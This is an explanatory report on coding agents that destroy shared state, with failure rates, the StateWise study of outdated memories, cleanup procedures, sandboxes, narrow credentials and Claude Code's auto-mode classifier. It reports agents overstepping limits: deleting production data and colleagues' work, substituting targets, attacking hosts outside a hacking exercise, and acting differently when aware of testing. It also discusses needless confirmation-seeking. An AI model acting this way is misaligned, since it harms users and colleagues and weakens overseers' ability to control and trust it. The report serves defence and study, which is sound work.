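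Neither calculation can account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found stated awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because there was so much awareness and so little time for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

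An agent's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples with no rules about the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It had often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced Astra's actions.

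### What a rate means for a busy team

If the rates from OpenAI's simulation applied to a team whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, the expected number of serious events per day would be the rate multiplied by 1,000. For Astra, that is 34 ÷ 54,218 × 1,000, or about 0.63. The chance of a day without a serious event would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, where p is the rate per task.

| Team running 1,000 tasks a day | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
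|---|---|---|
| Expected serious events per day | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| Expected serious events in five days | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Chance of at least one on a given day | 74% | 47% |

Even with the better model, the team can expect about three events a week that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Most of these may not destroy anything. If one in ten were a deletion, which is purely a guess, Astra would delete something about every 16 working days.

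These figures are only a rough guide for the team. Sampling error alone means Astra's figure could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.89 events a day, and errors in the simulation could move it further. The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, whose projects, permissions and habits may differ a lot from the team's. OpenAI also simulated only the last response in each session, so if the team counts a session with ten requests as one task, the agent has more chances to go wrong in that task than it had in each simulation.

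The calculation of daily chances also treats each task as independent, but 50 agents may receive the same faulty instruction or the same token with too many permissions. The team could then go weeks without an incident and have 30 in one afternoon, with the long-run average unchanged.

The rates are least informative about the disaster the team probably worries about most. Even if no agent wiped a production database in the 54,218 simulated tasks, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. A sample of this size would then contain three wipes on average, but about one sample in 20 would contain none. This team completes 18,000 tasks in 18 days, so at that rate it would average one wiped database every 18 days.

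## Rules for touching, removing and reporting

An agent should change only what its task requires, delete only what it can show it created, and tell the user what it left behind. These rules would have prevented many of the losses described above, but they can conflict. If an agent has a strong duty to clean up, it looks for things to delete and eventually deletes a colleague's work. A strong duty to preserve makes it leave anything it isn't sure about, so old branches, servers and database copies pile up.

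Wrongly deleting something is usually worse than wrongly keeping it, because lost work may be unrecoverable, while most clutter does little harm. Keeping things when in doubt is therefore a good default, though it will occasionally be expensive.

A record of what an agent has created removes much of the conflict, because the agent can delete its own things with confidence and doesn't have to guess about anyone else's. It can report anything else that looks like waste to someone who knows what it is for.

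### The procedure

Before acting, the agent should:

1. Find out which environment the command will reach and who owns it. The task's description is not enough. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the volume it deleted held production data.
2. Work out exactly what the target is. For a file, this means following any links to see where the path leads. For a cloud resource, it means looking up the name behind the identifier.
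3. Check every remembered fact that the action depends on. Another person may have changed the branch, the folder or the permission since the agent last looked.

While acting, it should:

4. Choose an operation that someone can undo. An agent can rename a folder before deleting it, or switch a server off and leave its disk in place. The renamed folder then goes into the creation record, or it will become a leftover.
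5. Preview each deletion and compare the list with the request. `git clean -nxd` shows what `git clean -fxd` would delete. It shows a wholly untracked folder as one line, so the agent also has to look inside. `terraform plan -destroy` lists the resources that `terraform destroy` would remove, none of which appear in the command itself.
6. Write an entry for each new item before creating it, and add the identifier when the reply arrives. If the reply gets lost or the session crashes, the unfinished entry shows that something may exist.
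7. Stop and tell the user if a named target is missing, instead of choosing a substitute as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the virtual machines.

Afterwards, it should:

8. Remove what the record shows it created and nobody needs, and leave the rest.
9. Report what remains, what it costs and what went wrong, including damage that the agent has already repaired. Recovery often depends on speed, because Git and cloud providers keep deleted data only for a limited time.

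Most of these checks take a single read-only command, and an agent that is only reading files doesn't need them. They work best immediately before the action. If an agent confirms at noon that a folder is unused and deletes it at three, a colleague may have started using it in between.

### Facts that have gone out of date

Agents increasingly carry notes from one task to the next, such as where the test database is, which branches accept direct pushes and what the developer prefers. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a note is no longer true. They sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. A model searched these for chains of events in which an agent relied on an earlier fact despite evidence against it, and this had a visible consequence, such as a failed task or an unsafe change. The model proposed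 60 chains, of which 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order.

This doesn't mean that 40% of sessions contain such a failure, because one session could contribute several chains. Most of the sessions also came from one family of agents. The audit can't prove that the outdated fact caused the trouble, and Peng and colleagues call the chains "candidates".

Their experiment gives better evidence of cause. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 coding tasks with a set of stored records, then changed one record and kept everything else the same. The right outcome was to act in 125 of the tasks and to stop in the other 25.

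| The one record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise checking it | 93.3% | 0.0% |

A single wrong record made the agent act unsafely in more than two-fifths of its runs. Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to help the agent complete its task, because it then lacked a fact it needed.

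StateWise is a program that steps in before an agent does anything with outside effects. It removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the model plan again. If the plan changes, the action depended on that record. Suppose an agent has a stored record that a branch is unprotected and proposes a forced push. When StateWise changes the record to "protected", the agent instead proposes a pull request (a request for colleagues to accept a change). StateWise then looks up the branch's current protection with a read-only query. If only the developer can know the answer, it asks the developer about that one fact. It corrects the stored record, and the agent makes a new plan, which StateWise checks before anything runs.

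Correcting the record matters because blocking one bad push leaves the wrong record in place for the next task. Peng and colleagues tested this with 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and files between tasks but keeping the stored records. The agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely with StateWise, compared with 1% when the wrong record was left in place.

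A general reminder to check the current state worked much less well. Agents given this reminder looked at the workspace in 105 of 150 runs. They reached a correct and safe outcome in 42% of all runs, compared with 88.7% for StateWise, and still took unsafe actions in 15.3%. The third step of the procedure therefore has to be specific. The agent should name the fact that makes the action right and look it up.

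These figures probably overstate how well StateWise would work in practice. Its creators built the test themselves, planted one error per task and simulated the developer's answers. A real project may have several outdated notes and a developer who isn't available to answer. Peng and colleagues also say that StateWise would need more ways to look up facts to work with outside services. Those services include the cloud accounts where some of the worst losses happened.

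### A creation record at the end of a task

Suppose Ana asks an agent to find out why a nightly import is slow, put a fix on a branch called "import-fix" and test it in staging. The agent creates six things along the way. When the fix is ready, the agent goes through its record of them and checks the current state of each one.

| Item | Identifier in the record | Purpose | State at the end | Decision |
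|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | `import-fix` | Ana's request | tests pass | keep |
| Worktree | `/work/import-trial` | experiments | nothing uncommitted | remove |
| Branch | `import-trial`, last commit `9c41e7` | experiments | last commit unchanged | remove |
| Database copy | `staging-copy-7f3`, Frankfurt | a safe place to test | Ben connected at 14:10 | leave and report |
| Background process | 48213, started 13:02 | loads sample data | start time matches | stop |
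| Access token | `import-test` | access to the copy | only the agent has used it | revoke |

The identifiers include more than names. An operating system reuses process numbers, so the agent also compares the start time to avoid stopping somebody else's program. If "import-trial" had a newer last commit than the recorded one, a colleague might have started building on it, and the agent should leave it alone.

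The agent made the database copy, but Ben, a colleague, has since connected to it, so deleting it now would interrupt his work. The record proves who created an item, but the agent still has to check whether anyone now depends on it.

The order of removal matters too. The agent stops the background process first, because that process is still writing to the database copy. It removes the worktree before the branch, since Git won't delete a branch that is checked out in a worktree. The agent revokes the token last, in case it needs to look at the copy again.

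Git will also refuse an ordinary deletion of "import-trial", because nobody has merged its experiments into another branch. This is one of the few refusals the agent can reasonably override, because the record shows that the agent made every commit on the branch, and Ana can restore the branch for some weeks if the agent reports the last commit.

The final message could be quite short:

```
Done:     The fix is on import-fix. The staging test passed.
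Removed:  worktree import-trial, branch import-trial (last commit 9c41e7),
          process 48213, token import-test
Left:     database copy staging-copy-7f3, Frankfurt, about $10 a day.
          Ben has been connected since 14:10. Check with Ben before deleting.
Problem:  The first test locked the staging orders table for 4 minutes at 13:20.
```

The lock was gone by the time the task ended, so Ana would learn about it only if the agent reported it. Otherwise, a colleague might spend an afternoon trying to explain the four minutes.

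The agent should keep the record in a file, so that it survives when the harness condenses the conversation. The agent created this file too, so either the team needs to agree on where to keep it, or the agent should delete it after copying its contents into the report.

### Where the rule becomes difficult

A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" wants it to delete things it did not create, which the rule would forbid if taken literally. The rule needs an exception for items the user has specifically agreed to delete, and a word like "old" doesn't identify specific branches. Without asking, the agent can list each branch with its last author, the date of its last commit and whether another branch already contains its commits. The user can then approve the list in one reply. In Anthropic's case of the deleted remote branches, approving such a list would have taken the user perhaps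 a minute. The agent should also separate the user's own branches from their colleagues', because one programmer's approval may not be enough to delete another's work.

If a colleague edits the same file as the agent during a task, restoring the agent's saved copy would erase the colleague's edit too, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's test. The rule therefore has to apply to individual changes instead of whole files. The agent should read the file again just before writing to it and, if it needs to undo something, remove only its own lines. When both have changed the same lines, it should ask the user. OpenAI added instructions to Codex's command-line version for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, and also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave such edits alone.

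Suppose an agent finds a server that costs $2.15 an hour and that nobody seems to use. The agent didn't create the server, so under the rule it should report it and leave it running. If the owner is away for a 60-hour weekend, waiting costs about $130, a modest price for not switching off what may be somebody's standby system. At the DN42 agent's rate of about $272 an hour, the same weekend would cost over $16,000, and the case for waiting looks much weaker. A team can agree in advance that an agent may switch off an unclaimed server above a certain cost after trying to reach its owner. The agent should still leave the disk alone so that the owner can restart the server.

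The hardest case may be a resource made by another agent working for the same user. The two agents often share a credential, so the provider's log lists everything under one account, and the other agent may still need the resource for an unfinished job. An agent should delete it only if the other agent's record lists it and that agent has finished with it or handed it over. Giving each task its own tag makes this easy to check. A main agent does have a claim to what its own subagents create, provided that each subagent returns its creation record along with its results.

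### Does all this asking make agents useless?

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. An agent that stops 30 times in an afternoon to ask for permission saves its user little work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card calls this problem "unnecessary confirmation-seeking as task avoidance", meaning that the agent asks for permission when it could already act and neither a policy nor an ambiguity requires a question. OpenAI tests whether a monitor can spot this behaviour, mainly from the model's reasoning, so the test doesn't measure how often agents do it.

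That definition is compatible with the procedure above. It would be a failure for the agent to ask before deleting a scratch folder that it made an hour ago. "Clean up old branches" is ambiguous, so asking what it means is part of the job. OpenAI also found the opposite fault in GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to assume that an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. A developer who penalises only needless questions could make that fault worse.

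StateWise offers the objection little support. In runs that all contained a wrong record, Peng and colleagues' agent completed 27.2% of the tasks that required it to act when it worked without approval, and 23.2% when it had to request approval for its proposed action. Requesting approval therefore lowered completion by about four percentage points and prevented all the observed harm. It didn't help the agent complete more tasks because a refusal stops a bad action without identifying which of the agent's beliefs is wrong. Asking whether a branch is still unprotected is more useful than asking for permission to push.

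A rough calculation can show when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a deletion is wrong, *q* the chance that the user would notice the error if asked, *L* the time lost if the deletion goes ahead wrongly, and *c* the time the question takes. Asking pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a question takes five minutes and users notice half of all errors. For an unfamiliar branch with a 5% chance of being needed and 16 hours of work on it, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 960, or 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. For the agent's own scratch folder, with a 0.1% chance of error and an hour of work at stake, the expected loss is about two seconds, so it doesn't need to ask. Rough guesses at the probabilities are enough here because the two results are so far apart. The formula is least useful for losses that a team can't measure in hours, such as losing its only copy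 of customer records, and the agent should always ask in those cases.

Asking one question about a list of 40 branches also takes far less time than asking 40 questions, and an agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits. Users can settle some questions in advance. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of its always-on agents define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check takes place before an agent acts.

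### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives an example much like many of the incidents: a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI classes this as a misunderstanding of the task. It tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask where appropriate, and to take "extra care" with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. Under the same rules, text returned by a tool has no authority of its own, so if a file in a repository contains the words "safe to delete", the agent can treat them as a clue but not as permission.

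OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Agents often face such situations because few users list the things they want left alone. In explaining its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in the missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

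Several changes to OpenAI's Model Spec are relevant to shared state. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that a new subsection covers how models should use memories and other context to judge what people want. Memories should be used with care, because StateWise shows that one can be accurate when an agent stores it and wrong when the agent uses it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that models should make errors and risks visible, which supports reporting damage as well as success.

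The change to side effects is more debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that between the two editions OpenAI had moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. That may be true when the effects fall on the user, but in a shared repository they often fall on colleagues, who aren't in the conversation and can't object when a user tells the agent not to worry about side effects. OpenAI's other rules on harm may still protect those colleagues in serious cases.

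Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, which remains at root level, says that a model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when there are signs that it is in a simulation or test. This rule prevents an agent from deleting a database because it has decided the database is probably fake. Mowshowitz reasonably objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. The revision also includes a note against getting around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not delete a server shouldn't have a subagent delete it.

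Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants it to put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delays from waiting for a person, such as making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Despite their different emphases, the two companies give similar advice, which is to keep working when a mistake would be easy to undo and to stop when it would not.

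Neither document describes what the models do in practice. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that a team can find out how closely they follow it only by checking them in use.

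## Sandboxes, separate copies and narrow credentials

A written rule works only if the model follows it, but an operating system or cloud provider can enforce a limit regardless of the model's judgment. The limit holds even when an agent mistakes a home directory for a temporary folder.

### One delete command in the Codex sandbox

Suppose Ana's project is in `/Users/ana/shop` on a Mac. An agent in Codex confuses a temporary folder with Ana's home directory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and runs `rm -rf /Users/ana`. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's commands can by default write only to the project folder and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and they have no network access. The command then runs as follows:

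1. Codex starts `rm` through Seatbelt, the sandboxing system built into macOS, with a profile that lists what the command may do.
2. `rm` asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to remove a file such as `/Users/ana/Documents/tax.pdf`.
3. The kernel checks the file's location against the profile, finds it outside the writable folders and refuses.
4. `rm` prints an error and tries the next file. It gets the same refusal until it reaches `/Users/ana/shop`, where the profile allows changes, and deletes Ana's project files.
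5. It can't delete `/Users/ana/shop/.git`, because Codex makes that folder read-only even inside the project.

Ana loses uncommitted edits and untracked files in the project, but keeps the home directory and every commit, which the same command would have deleted without the sandbox.

On Linux, Codex runs commands through a program called Bubblewrap, which makes the file system read-only to them except in folders designated as writable. It also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that restricts which requests a program can make. OpenAI's February 2026 system card mentioned Landlock, another kernel feature, which limits access to files. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

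OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that a command's sandbox limits also apply to any program it starts. The sandbox therefore blocks a Python script from deleting files wherever it would block `rm`.

The read-only `.git` folder also blocks `git reset --hard` and `git branch -D`, because both need to write to it. It doesn't block `git clean -xfd`, which deletes files outside that folder. An agent also needs permission to run `git commit`, which would best protect its work. The code editor Zed has similar defaults, but its agents can't request write access to `.git`.

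### Containers and Claude Code's sandbox

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent ran only in a cloud container, an isolated environment that has its own files but shares its host's kernel. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explained that an agent could accidentally destroy data in a remote database if it had network access, or local files if it ran on a user's computer, and agents have since done both.

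The cloud version, which still exists, installs the project's libraries while online. Before the agent starts, it removes any secrets and disconnects the network unless the user has allowed internet access. The user receives the agent's changes to review. Its container is temporary, so stray files and background processes disappear with it.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap too, but Anthropic leaves it off by default.

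| | Codex on a laptop | Codex in the cloud | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | yes | yes | no |
| Where commands can write | project and temporary folders | the container | project folder and a temporary folder |
| Git history | read-only | the container's own copy | writable, except some settings and scripts |
| Network | off | off after setup | new sites need approval |

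Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests that users who want one boundary around everything run the whole agent in a container or a similar enclosure.

The sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, which may matter for cases like the September deletion through a Windows junction. On other systems, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, but a user can set it to refuse to start instead. Users can also check the sandbox by asking the agent to create an empty file in the home directory, which should fail.

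By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can still read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords and tokens. The PocketOS agent found its token in such a file. Users can block particular files or have Claude Code mask a credential, so that commands receive a placeholder and a separate program inserts the real value into requests to approved sites. Masking stops a token from leaking into a log, but the requests still have all the token's authority, so the agent can still delete a storage volume if the token allows it.

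### Clones, worktrees and several agents at once

Two sandboxed agents can still edit the same file in the same project, so each agent needs its own working files. It can get them from a worktree or from a clone, which is a complete second copy of the repository.

| | Two worktrees | Two clones |
|---|---|---|
| Working files and uncommitted edits | separate | separate |
| Local branches | shared | separate |
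| Edits set aside with `git stash` | shared | separate |
| Remote repository | shared | usually shared |
| Test servers and databases on the machine | shared | shared |

Worktrees are quick to create and take little space, but tidying up in one can delete a colleague's branches or stashed edits. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it lets an agent in a linked worktree write to the main repository's `.git` folder so that the agent can commit. A clone is safer for an agent that will run unattended.

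*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The agent works in its own clone and can read the developer's repository but not write to it. The developer has to fetch the agent's changes from the clone, so nothing the agent does to its own branches can damage the developer's.

Several agents can work on one project without overwriting each other's work if each starts from the same commit, has its own branch, and uses its own database copy and network port for testing. The team then merges the branches one at a time. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict instead of silently keeping the later version.

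Git won't catch every clash, however. Suppose one agent renames a function from `total` to `order_total`, while another adds a file that calls `total`. The branches merge cleanly but the program breaks, so the team has to run the tests after each merge.

The shared remote needs its own protection. Most code-hosting sites can refuse forced pushes and deletions on chosen branches. If a team lets agents change only branches whose names begin with `agent/`, an agent that misunderstands an instruction to "clean up old branches" can't delete a colleague's branch.

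Agents in separate folders also still share the computer's memory and processor time. Cursor found that agents on one computer competed for these resources with each other and with the user, so it gives each of its cloud agents a virtual machine. The company reported, in an announcement that also promotes this service, that such agents created more than 30% of the code changes it merged.

### Disposable databases

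An agent can work on a copy of a database, much like a clone of a repository, so that its mistakes don't damage the original. A team can export the original and load it into a new database, but this may take hours and double the storage. Some services instead offer branches, which initially share the original's stored data, and save a separate version only of the parts that change. If an agent alters 2 gigabytes of a 500-gigabyte database, the branch needs roughly 2 gigabytes of extra space.

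Ideally, the harness creates the database copy before the task, gives the agent a password that works only there, and deletes the copy afterwards. The agent then never needs permission to create or delete databases, and the copy is still deleted if the agent crashes. The separation fails if the agent can also read the production password, or if the test and production names lead to the same database, as they did at Replit.

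After testing a migration, the agent hands over the script, not the altered data. A script that passes the test may still be unsafe in production, because changing a table may lock it for a few milliseconds when it has a hundred sample rows but for several minutes when it has a hundred million. A full copy of the production data gives a better test, but the team has to disguise or protect any customer records in it.

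### Accounts, tokens and hard limits in the cloud

AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to decide how much damage would be acceptable if it did. A separate cloud account for each agent is the simplest boundary. The account's credentials don't work on the team's resources unless someone grants access, and its bill shows only the agent's spending. Everything in the account belongs to the agent's work, so a cleanup there can't delete a colleague's server by mistake.

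Many tasks involve resources in the team's own account, so the agent needs a narrow credential for them. On AWS, permissions belong to a role, and a program can request a temporary token for that role with a further restriction, called a session policy. The token allows only what both permit:

*token's permissions* = *role's permissions* ∩ *session policy*

For example, if a role can read and write all of a team's staging files but the session policy allows only reading, the token can only read. Adding permission to delete to the session policy would have no effect, because the role doesn't include it.

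In an AWS example, the token lasts an hour. An old token forgotten in a file would then no longer work, but expiry wouldn't have stopped an agent with a fresh token from making a nine-second deletion. Limits on what a token can do matter more, and PocketOS's token lacked them.

Programmers who use a ready-made agent usually can't make it request a new token for every operation. But they can use its settings to choose a role with few permissions, and a security team can attach a permission boundary, which caps what that role can ever do.

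AWS can also distinguish an agent from the person whose credentials it uses. Requests through the MCP servers that AWS runs carry a label, and AWS publishes a policy that allows labelled requests to read stored files but not delete them. The developer's own rights don't change. But commands the agent runs in an ordinary shell don't carry the label, so the team should also remove the role's permission to delete files.

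Deletion protection makes a provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the protection off. Amazon's managed databases have this setting, which should have made AWS refuse to delete the DataTalks.Club database when the agent ran `terraform destroy`. It works only if the agent can't change the setting. It also protects the database but not its contents, so an agent with the right password could still drop every table.

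AWS caps the number of virtual processors an account can run in each region, and a team can keep that cap low to put a hard limit on server spending. At the earlier DN42 price of about 4.5 cents per processor per hour, 16 processors cost at most about $17 a day, while the DN42 agent's planned servers needed 240 processors. The team also has to block other regions and set separate limits on storage, outgoing data and model usage.

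### A permission policy in words

A policy for Ana's agent, which had to find out why a nightly import was slow, might look like this:

- **Files:** The agent may read and change files in its own clone of the project. It may read the deployment settings but not change them, and it may not read password files.
- **Repository:** It may push to branches that begin with `agent/`. It may not force a push or delete any other branch.
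- **Database:** It may do anything to the copy the harness made for it, and may only read the staging database. It has no access to production.
- **Cloud:** It may start servers in one region, up to 16 virtual processors in total, if it labels them with the task's name. It may stop or delete only resources with that label, and may not change labels, permissions or deletion protection.
- **Network:** It may reach the code host, the library index and the two databases.
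- **Time:** Its credentials expire after an hour, and the harness renews them only while the task is running.

Much of the file and network part resembles a sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions*. That profile makes a project writable, keeps one settings folder read-only, hides password files and allows access to a few named sites.

The policy would have blocked the main damage at PocketOS, Replit and DN42, because none of those agents could have reached production or rented so many servers. It wouldn't guarantee that the agent fixes the import correctly, and the agent could still waste 16 processors all day or delete its own unfinished work.

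### What remains within reach

A coding agent has to change files in its workspace, and permission to change them normally includes permission to delete them. In OpenAI's permission profiles, "write" covers both. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions that users of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can let the agent edit a folder's files without letting it delete any. That would prevent some accidents, but an agent can still ruin a file by replacing its contents.

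Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* describes an April 2026 case of a Codex agent rewriting a project from Python to Go. The agent decided that the new version was complete enough, began to clean up and deleted the whole project. A limit on writing outside the project would not have saved those files, so the size of the workspace matters. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, but its published settings let the sandbox write to the whole `~/development` folder. If a programmer keeps all their projects there, one mistaken path could affect them all.

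Isolation also helps less when the job is to change production. Docker, which sells sandboxes, argues that a read-only credential would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, because Kiro could only have proposed its "delete and recreate" plan to the engineer. The argument is convincing for diagnosing the fault, but a person or agent with permission to change the live service still has to apply the fix.

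A team can at least narrow that permission. An agent that updates one service's settings doesn't need permission to delete the environment that service runs in, though it can still cause an outage by entering a wrong setting. A production migration is harder to restrict, because an account that can change a table's structure can often remove a column and the data in it. The team then has to rely on checking the change beforehand and being able to reverse it.

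### Why people switch the sandbox off

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Respondents' difficulties included setting up the environment and sharing files with it. The figure is only an informal indication, because Prasakis was designing a sandbox at the time and recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums.

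Blocked network access is frustrating when the tests need a missing library and the agent can't download it. OpenAI originally kept Codex's cloud containers offline while the agent worked, but relaxed this after users asked to choose for themselves. Users can now allow particular sites for each project.

Some tools fail even after the user approves a site. Claude Code routes network traffic through a proxy that checks each destination, but most database drivers ignore the proxy and can't connect. Other tools need to write to a settings folder outside the project. Some versions of Ubuntu Linux also prevent Bubblewrap from starting until the user changes a system setting.

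Full access stops all these errors at once, but it also removes the protection that was missing in most of the reported Sol deletions. Allowing one extra folder or site usually solves the same problem, but the user first has to work out which one the tool needs. Teams can spare their members this work by preparing a container with the libraries already installed.

### What isolation costs

Sandboxes usually add only a small delay. *Airlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, compared the same agent with and without it, running each task six times. The average task took 91.4 seconds with the sandbox and 85.7 without it, an increase of 7%. The time spent on the machine's system operations rose by 33%, but this made little difference overall because the agent spent over 70% of each task waiting for model calls.

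Stronger isolation can take longer to set up. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates it from the host better than a container, but according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), a full one often takes tens of seconds to start. If it took 20 seconds and the harness started a new machine for each of 200 commands, the agent would wait for more than an hour. Starting one machine for the whole task would take 20 seconds. Lighter virtual machines start faster, and *Sandlock* (2026) aims for less than a hundredth of a second by using features of the existing Linux kernel.

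DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains agents in containers for most software tasks and in small virtual machines for security work and for operating a computer through its screen, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). The virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

These timings don't show how many tasks fail because a sandbox blocks something they need. Comparisons of task success with and without a sandbox are much harder to find, and the difference would depend heavily on the setup. A project with its libraries already installed might have no extra failures, while one that needs a live outside service could fail every time.

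A sandbox can also save users time. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before each routine command. The 5.7 seconds that Airlock added to an average task may well be less than a person needs to read and answer one prompt.

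## Approval prompts and automatic checks on commands

A sandbox may permit changes that the user doesn't want, and many tasks require actions outside it, such as pushing a branch or restarting a server. The oldest safeguard for such steps is to have the agent stop and ask the user. In January 2025, OpenAI told Operator, its agent for using websites, to ask for "final confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects", according to the copy of the instructions in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator had to ask before deleting things, editing data or moving files, but not before intermediate steps such as putting an item in a shopping cart.

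Coding agents reach such steps far more often. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. If a task needs 200 approvals and each takes ten seconds, the user spends more than half an hour on them.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company doesn't explain how it measured either figure, so the difference may not be a real increase.

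A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How users avoid the prompts is more informative. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts a Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files too.

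OpenAI found similar rules among Codex users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one user whose settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections off.

Even people who read approval prompts can fail to see what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Grigorev had the same difficulty at DataTalks.Club, because `terraform destroy` didn't show that the production database was among the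 resources to be destroyed.

People who check an agent's code carefully may pay less attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that an action's effects may never appear in the finished code, so a later review won't catch them.

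Users may think more carefully about approval prompts when there are fewer of them and each covers more work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the gap alone doesn't show that users read plans more carefully.

### How auto mode checks a command

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. It replaces most prompts with a second model, the classifier, which reviews an action before it runs. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order of the checks:

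1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, allow it or require a prompt. It ignores rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one covering every Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with some exceptions for protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method or ask the user.

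The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, apart from simple lookups, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the output because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. In the company's tests, including both also made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions.

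The default rules separate ordinary work from actions that could destroy somebody else's:

| Area | Allowed by default | Blocked by default |
|---|---|---|
| Git | ordinary pushes to the current repository | forced pushes, `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd` |
| Files | edits in the project folder | irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session |
| Cloud and shared machines | deleting jobs the agent created in the same session | mass deletion of cloud storage, `terraform destroy`, deleting a database that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name |

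In the last row, much as with a creation record, whether the agent may delete an item depends on whether the agent made it. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code also runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result, which shows whether any uncommitted work is at risk.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

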